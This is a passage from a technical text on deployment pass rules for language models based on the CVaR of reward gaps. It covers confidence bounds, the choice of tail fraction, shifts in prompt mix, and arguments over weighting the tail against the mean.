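The ratio would not work for the reward gap because it depends on zero being a natural minimum, as it is for a win rate. The mean gap can be close to zero or negative, and dividing by it would produce huge or meaningless figures. A method with a mean gap of 0.1 and a CVaR of −1 would have a ratio of −10. Raising every gap by 0.1 would change the ratio to −4.5, although the distance between the mean and the CVaR would stay the same.

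## Using a tail criterion to decide on deployment

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether its tail is good enough, not only whether it is better than another model's. This requires a pass mark and a rule for what to do when the sample is too small to show whether the model meets it.

### A pass rule

1. Fix the reward model, the reference, the source and number of the test prompts, the tail fraction, the pass mark and the confidence level.
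2. Freeze the model, including its system prompt and sampling settings.
3. Run it on prompts that nobody used to train or select it, and compute the CVaR of the gap.
4. Compute a lower and an upper 95% confidence bound, each one-sided, by one of the methods described earlier.
5. Pass the model if the lower bound reaches the pass mark, and fail it if the upper bound is below the mark. Otherwise, declare the evidence insufficient.

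Suppose a team sets α = 0.1 and a pass mark of −2, then tests a model on 400 prompts. The reward gaps are roughly normal with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.25, so the CVaR estimate is −1.85, with a standard error of 0.12. The estimate is above the mark, but its confidence interval runs from −2.05 to −1.65. Because the interval includes −2, the model neither passes nor fails. With 400 prompts and this spread, a model needs an estimate of about −1.80 to pass and fails only below about −2.20.

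The team can test again with more prompts. If the true CVaR is −1.85, 700 prompts would give the model an even chance of passing, and about 1,600 would give it an 80% chance. These should all be new prompts, because adding to the original 400 until the model passes would make an inadequate model more likely to pass by chance. Testing several versions also raises the chance that at least one inadequate version passes. With five versions, the team can keep that chance at or below 5% by using 99% bounds instead of 95%.

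If the team samples the reference responses independently, the natural starting point for the pass mark is the CVaR of the reference model compared with itself, rather than zero. The team should measure this in advance on other prompts. The rule should also set a minimum mean gap, because a consistently mediocre model can exceed that CVaR. Passing gives no information about failures too rare to affect the tail.

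### Pass rules for agents and chatbots

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a rule of this kind for AI agents that do professional work with human reviewers. In the paper's test, 16 agent systems answered 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury after a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence. An oversight policy accepted answers above a cut-off and sent the rest to a reviewer, whom the researchers assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each system's cut-off on half the cases and tested it unchanged on the other 375. To pass, a system needed a lower 95% bound of at least 76% on its share of correct answers.

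Fifteen systems passed, although one passed only by sending every case to review. The exception was GLM-5.2, which scored 76.2% with a lower bound of 72.5%. Two systems with nearly equal accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed human review for 39.2% and 29.6% of cases.

The researchers had chosen each cut-off to beat the target by five points on the development half. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed with this margin and 46% without it, since a policy that just meets the target on the data used to choose it often falls short on new data. When success also required the agents to avoid serious procedural faults, two systems went from sending about 38% of cases to review to sending all of them.

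These results concern the share of correct answers, not a reward or a reward gap, and Chatrath and colleagues report no CVaR figures. They do describe a version of the rule for losses, which requires the upper confidence bound on CVaR to stay within a limit, with α = 0.99 meaning the worst 1%. They recommend computing the bound by bootstrap, reporting the number of observations in the tail, and declaring the evidence insufficient when there are too few. There would often be too few, since the worst 1% of 375 cases is fewer than four.

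An older rule rejects candidates that fail a tail criterion, then chooses the one with the highest mean reward from the rest. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, applied it to 20 system prompts for a chatbot running Flan-T5-XXL, now an old model. A prompt passed if, with 95% confidence, at least 92.5% of responses had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The researchers then picked the passing prompt with the highest mean helpfulness reward. The prompt with the highest mean reward of all 20 exceeded the toxicity limit on new data. This limit applies to the VaR of a loss, but the method can also bound CVaR.

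### Two simulated policies with similar averages

Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, proposes a similar filter that discards every policy whose CVaR or chance of breaking a constraint is too high, then chooses the remaining policy with the best mean. The worked example simulates total utility over 20 steps, with no language model and no reference response. Conditions start normal, and at each step they have a 2% chance of turning bad for the rest of the run. In normal conditions, a bold policy gains 1.2 per step and a cautious one gains 1. In bad conditions, both lose 2 per step, and the bold policy also loses 10 when conditions turn bad.

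| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Mean utility | 8.75 | 8.87 |
| Runs ending at −40 or below | 7.8% | 2.0% |
| CVaR at 0.05, as a loss (higher is worse) | 47.4 | 37.6 |
| The same CVaR, as utility (higher is better) | −47.4 | −37.6 |

The means differ by about 0.1 and the tails by almost 10. Duffey uses the example to argue that expected utility is not enough to separate the policies. But the cautious policy does better on both measures, so someone who looked only at the mean would also choose it.

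A small change to the simulation does produce a reversal. If the chance of conditions turning bad is 1% per step and the rules stay the same, the bold policy has the higher mean, 15.9 against 14.1, but still has a much lower CVaR, −43.5 against −33.9. A CVaR limit between those last two figures would reject the policy with the better average. The payoffs are invented, so the example shows how the filter works but not how often it would matter for real systems.

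### Choosing the tail fraction

The stakes are the most natural guide to choosing α. Liu and colleagues suggest a small α for medical advice, legal help and disaster management, and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where too much caution makes a model less useful. They doubt that one level suits every application and user, and leave open how to choose it for a particular deployment.

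A team can choose α by asking how common a failure must be before it matters. Suppose the team worries about a failure that affects one answer in 200. At α = 0.1, that failure makes up at most 5% of the tail, so the CVaR mostly averages over milder problems. At α = 0.01, it can make up half of the tail.

It is better to choose α by the stakes and then collect enough prompts for it than to let the sample size determine α. If the tail should contain at least 40 gaps, the smallest usable α is 0.01 with 4,000 prompts, 0.1 with 400, and 0.4 with 100. CVaR never falls as α grows, so if the sample size determined α, teams could make a fixed pass mark easier to meet by testing less. The model in the earlier example has a CVaR of −0.87 at α = 0.4 and −2.99 at α = 0.01, so a pass mark of −2 would be far easier to meet with 100 prompts than with 4,000.

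Evaluators can also report a curve of CVaR at several tail fractions, which helps readers whose tolerance for risk differs from the developer's. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives similar advice about the exchange rate between a system's usefulness and its costs. When nobody has agreed on a rate, it recommends reporting results over a range so that readers can see whether a ranking depends on the rate. The curve doesn't determine whether to deploy, however, and a team that sees it before choosing a tail fraction could pick one at which its model passes.

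A team that can't settle on one tail fraction can set a pass mark at each of several and require the model to meet all of them. The tests don't need a stricter confidence level, because a model that truly falls short at any one fraction has at most a 5% chance of passing the test at that fraction.

The pass mark is also a judgement. Duffey calls such thresholds institutional decisions, not objective truths, and points out that a small change in tolerance can greatly change which policies are acceptable. A report should therefore show how far the model's bound is from the pass mark, as well as whether the model passed.

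### When the mix of prompts changes

A CVaR estimate applies to the mix of prompts in the test. Suppose a model has a reward gap of −3 on questions about drug doses and 0.5 on everything else. The table shows how the CVaR changes as drug questions become more common after release.

| Share of drug questions | Mean gap | CVaR at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.36 | −0.9 |
| 8% | 0.22 | −2.3 |
| 12% | 0.08 | −3.0 |
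| 20% | −0.20 | −3.0 |

A model that comfortably met a CVaR pass mark of −2 at release would miss it once the share of drug questions doubled, although its mean gap would still be positive. CVaR falls ten times as fast as the mean until the bad gaps fill the tail. After that, only the mean keeps falling as bad gaps become more common.

Duffey states, without giving figures, that modest increases in the frequency or severity of bad conditions can affect the tail far more than the mean. In the simulation described above, only severity has this effect. If the loss per step in bad conditions rises from 2 to 2.2, the cautious policy's mean falls by 0.7 and its CVaR by 3.8. If the chance of conditions turning bad rises from 2% to 2.5% per step, the mean falls by 2.4 and CVaR by only 0.9. CVaR falls less in this case because conditions already turn bad in a third of runs, which is enough to fill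 the worst 5%.

A stricter tail fraction gives some protection. If no kind of prompt becomes more than c times as common, and the model responds to each prompt as before, then

CVaR at α after the change ≥ CVaR at α/c before it

This follows from the reweighting formula. Together, the change in the mix and the adversary's weights make any outcome at most c/α times as common, which is the adversary's limit at tail fraction α/c. In the table, CVaR at 0.05 with 4% drug questions is −2.3, the same as CVaR at 0.1 after their share doubles to 8%. A team that expects no kind of request to more than double could therefore test at half its chosen tail fraction.

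If the team has unscored prompts from the new mix, it can adjust the estimate more precisely. Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to estimate how many times more common each scored prompt is in the new mix, then keep each prompt with probability proportional to that ratio. They compute the bound on the prompts they keep and loosen it to allow for errors in the ratios. They tested this by bounding the median toxicity score, not the tail, when prompts shifted from ordinary chatbot requests to adversarial ones. The observed median was 0.00083, above the unadjusted bound of 0.00078. The adjusted bound held, but at 0.01541 it was almost 19 times the observed median. A tail bound would probably be even looser, because it depends on fewer prompts.

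Neither method covers kinds of prompts that were missing from the test. Chatrath and colleagues limit their claims to the case mix they tested and recommend monitoring after release. They also distinguish changes that require new runs from those that don't. For the reward gap, a new reward model requires rescoring the saved responses, while a new pass mark requires only comparing the existing bound with it. A new version of the language model or a different mix of users requires new responses.

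### Should the tail count for more than the average?

A release decision covers a huge number of answers, and when the answers are independent, their average outcome determines the total. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, gives the example of a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Faced with this choice once, many people would save the one, and Thoma considers that neither irrational nor immoral. But across 100 independent choices, taking the gamble every time saves 150 people on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the certain option would save. In a driving example, staying in lane has a 0.3% chance of killing one person, and changing lanes has a 0.1% chance of killing two. Over 100,000 such choices, always staying in lane to avoid double deaths would kill about 100 more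 people on average.

Thoma argues that the right attitude to risk depends on who is making the decision. An individual driver will probably face such a choice once at most, while a designer makes it for every car at the same time. An AI developer is in the designer's position. Methods A and B from the earlier section on rankings have mean gaps of 0.6 and 0.355. Over 10,000 independent answers, A's expected lead in total score is about 2,450 points, with a standard deviation of about 120, so B has practically no chance of a higher total, despite its much better tail.

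This argument is strong, but it requires outcomes to be independent. If there were a 10% chance that a release contained a fault giving every answer a gap of −3, and otherwise every gap were +1, the expected gap would still be 0.6, but producing more answers would not average out the risk. This justifies caution about the total, but it does not justify preferring CVaR across prompts to the mean. A test of one release would find either all good gaps or all bad ones, so the mean would reveal the fault as clearly as CVaR would.

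Defenders of the average can also argue that the reward should account for severity. The standard approach in AI design, as Thoma describes it, is to write all the goals and their relative importance into one objective and then maximise its expected value. If a dangerous answer is 100 times as bad as a useless one, its score should reflect that. The mean will then include the full harm, and giving the tail extra weight would count it twice.

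This argument is strong only if the reward measures harm accurately. Reward models trained on comparisons measure large gaps poorly, and CVaR uses the same scores as the mean. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a true gap of −300, but the reward model puts it at −3. That answer then contributes −0.003 to the mean instead of −0.3. If it falls in the worst tenth, it contributes −0.03 to CVaR instead of −3. CVaR gives the failure ten times the weight that the mean does, but both understate the harm by a factor of 100.

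Abbas and colleagues have a better way to handle harms that a reward weights wrongly. They argue that people can rank some harms by severity, such as a serious clinical error or the disclosure of sensitive personal data, but can't defensibly assign them numerical weights. They would leave these harms out of the score and cap the probability of each, regardless of any gains elsewhere. They argue for this way of setting up the decision but don't measure how badly learned rewards misweight harm. Checking the caps also takes a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a failure affects fewer than one answer in 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 answers without a single failure.

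The remaining argument for the tail is that losses fall on particular people, and a good answer for one person doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another. Thoma notes a related objection to maximising expected value, which is that it rates harming one person for certain the same as tossing a fair coin to decide which of two people to harm, although the coin seems fairer. CVaR over answers also doesn't depend on who bears the loss. Suppose 1,000 people each ask Method A 100 questions, and a tenth of all the answers have a gap of −3. If everyone gets ten of those answers, each person's average gap is 0.6, better than Method B would give them. If 100 people get all the bad answers, their average is −3. CVaR at 0.1 over all answers is −3 in both cases, but over people's averages it is 0.6 in the first case and −3 in the second. Concern for the people who lose most therefore supports computing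 CVaR over people's averages, which requires data on which users send which prompts.

Even when bad answers are spread evenly across users, the good answers a person receives make up for the bad ones only if later benefits can offset the harm. Ninety well-written emails may make up for ten clumsy ones, but not for a dangerous drug dose. The average is therefore a reasonable basis for releasing a writing assistant that people use every day, but a system that can do lasting harm with a single answer also needs a tail limit and caps on the worst failures.

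Users also differ in how much risk they accept. Thoma mentions the principle that, when choosing for people whose risk attitudes are unknown, one should adopt the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Another option is to let users choose their own risk setting, which may be technically possible, since Liu and colleagues trained an adjustable model.

A developer who uses the tail to filter models and the mean to rank those that pass doesn't have to decide how many points of average gap a point of CVaR is worth. But the cut-off is sharp. With a pass mark of −2, a model whose lower bound is −2.01 is rejected in favor of one whose bound is −1.99, no matter how much better the first model's average is.
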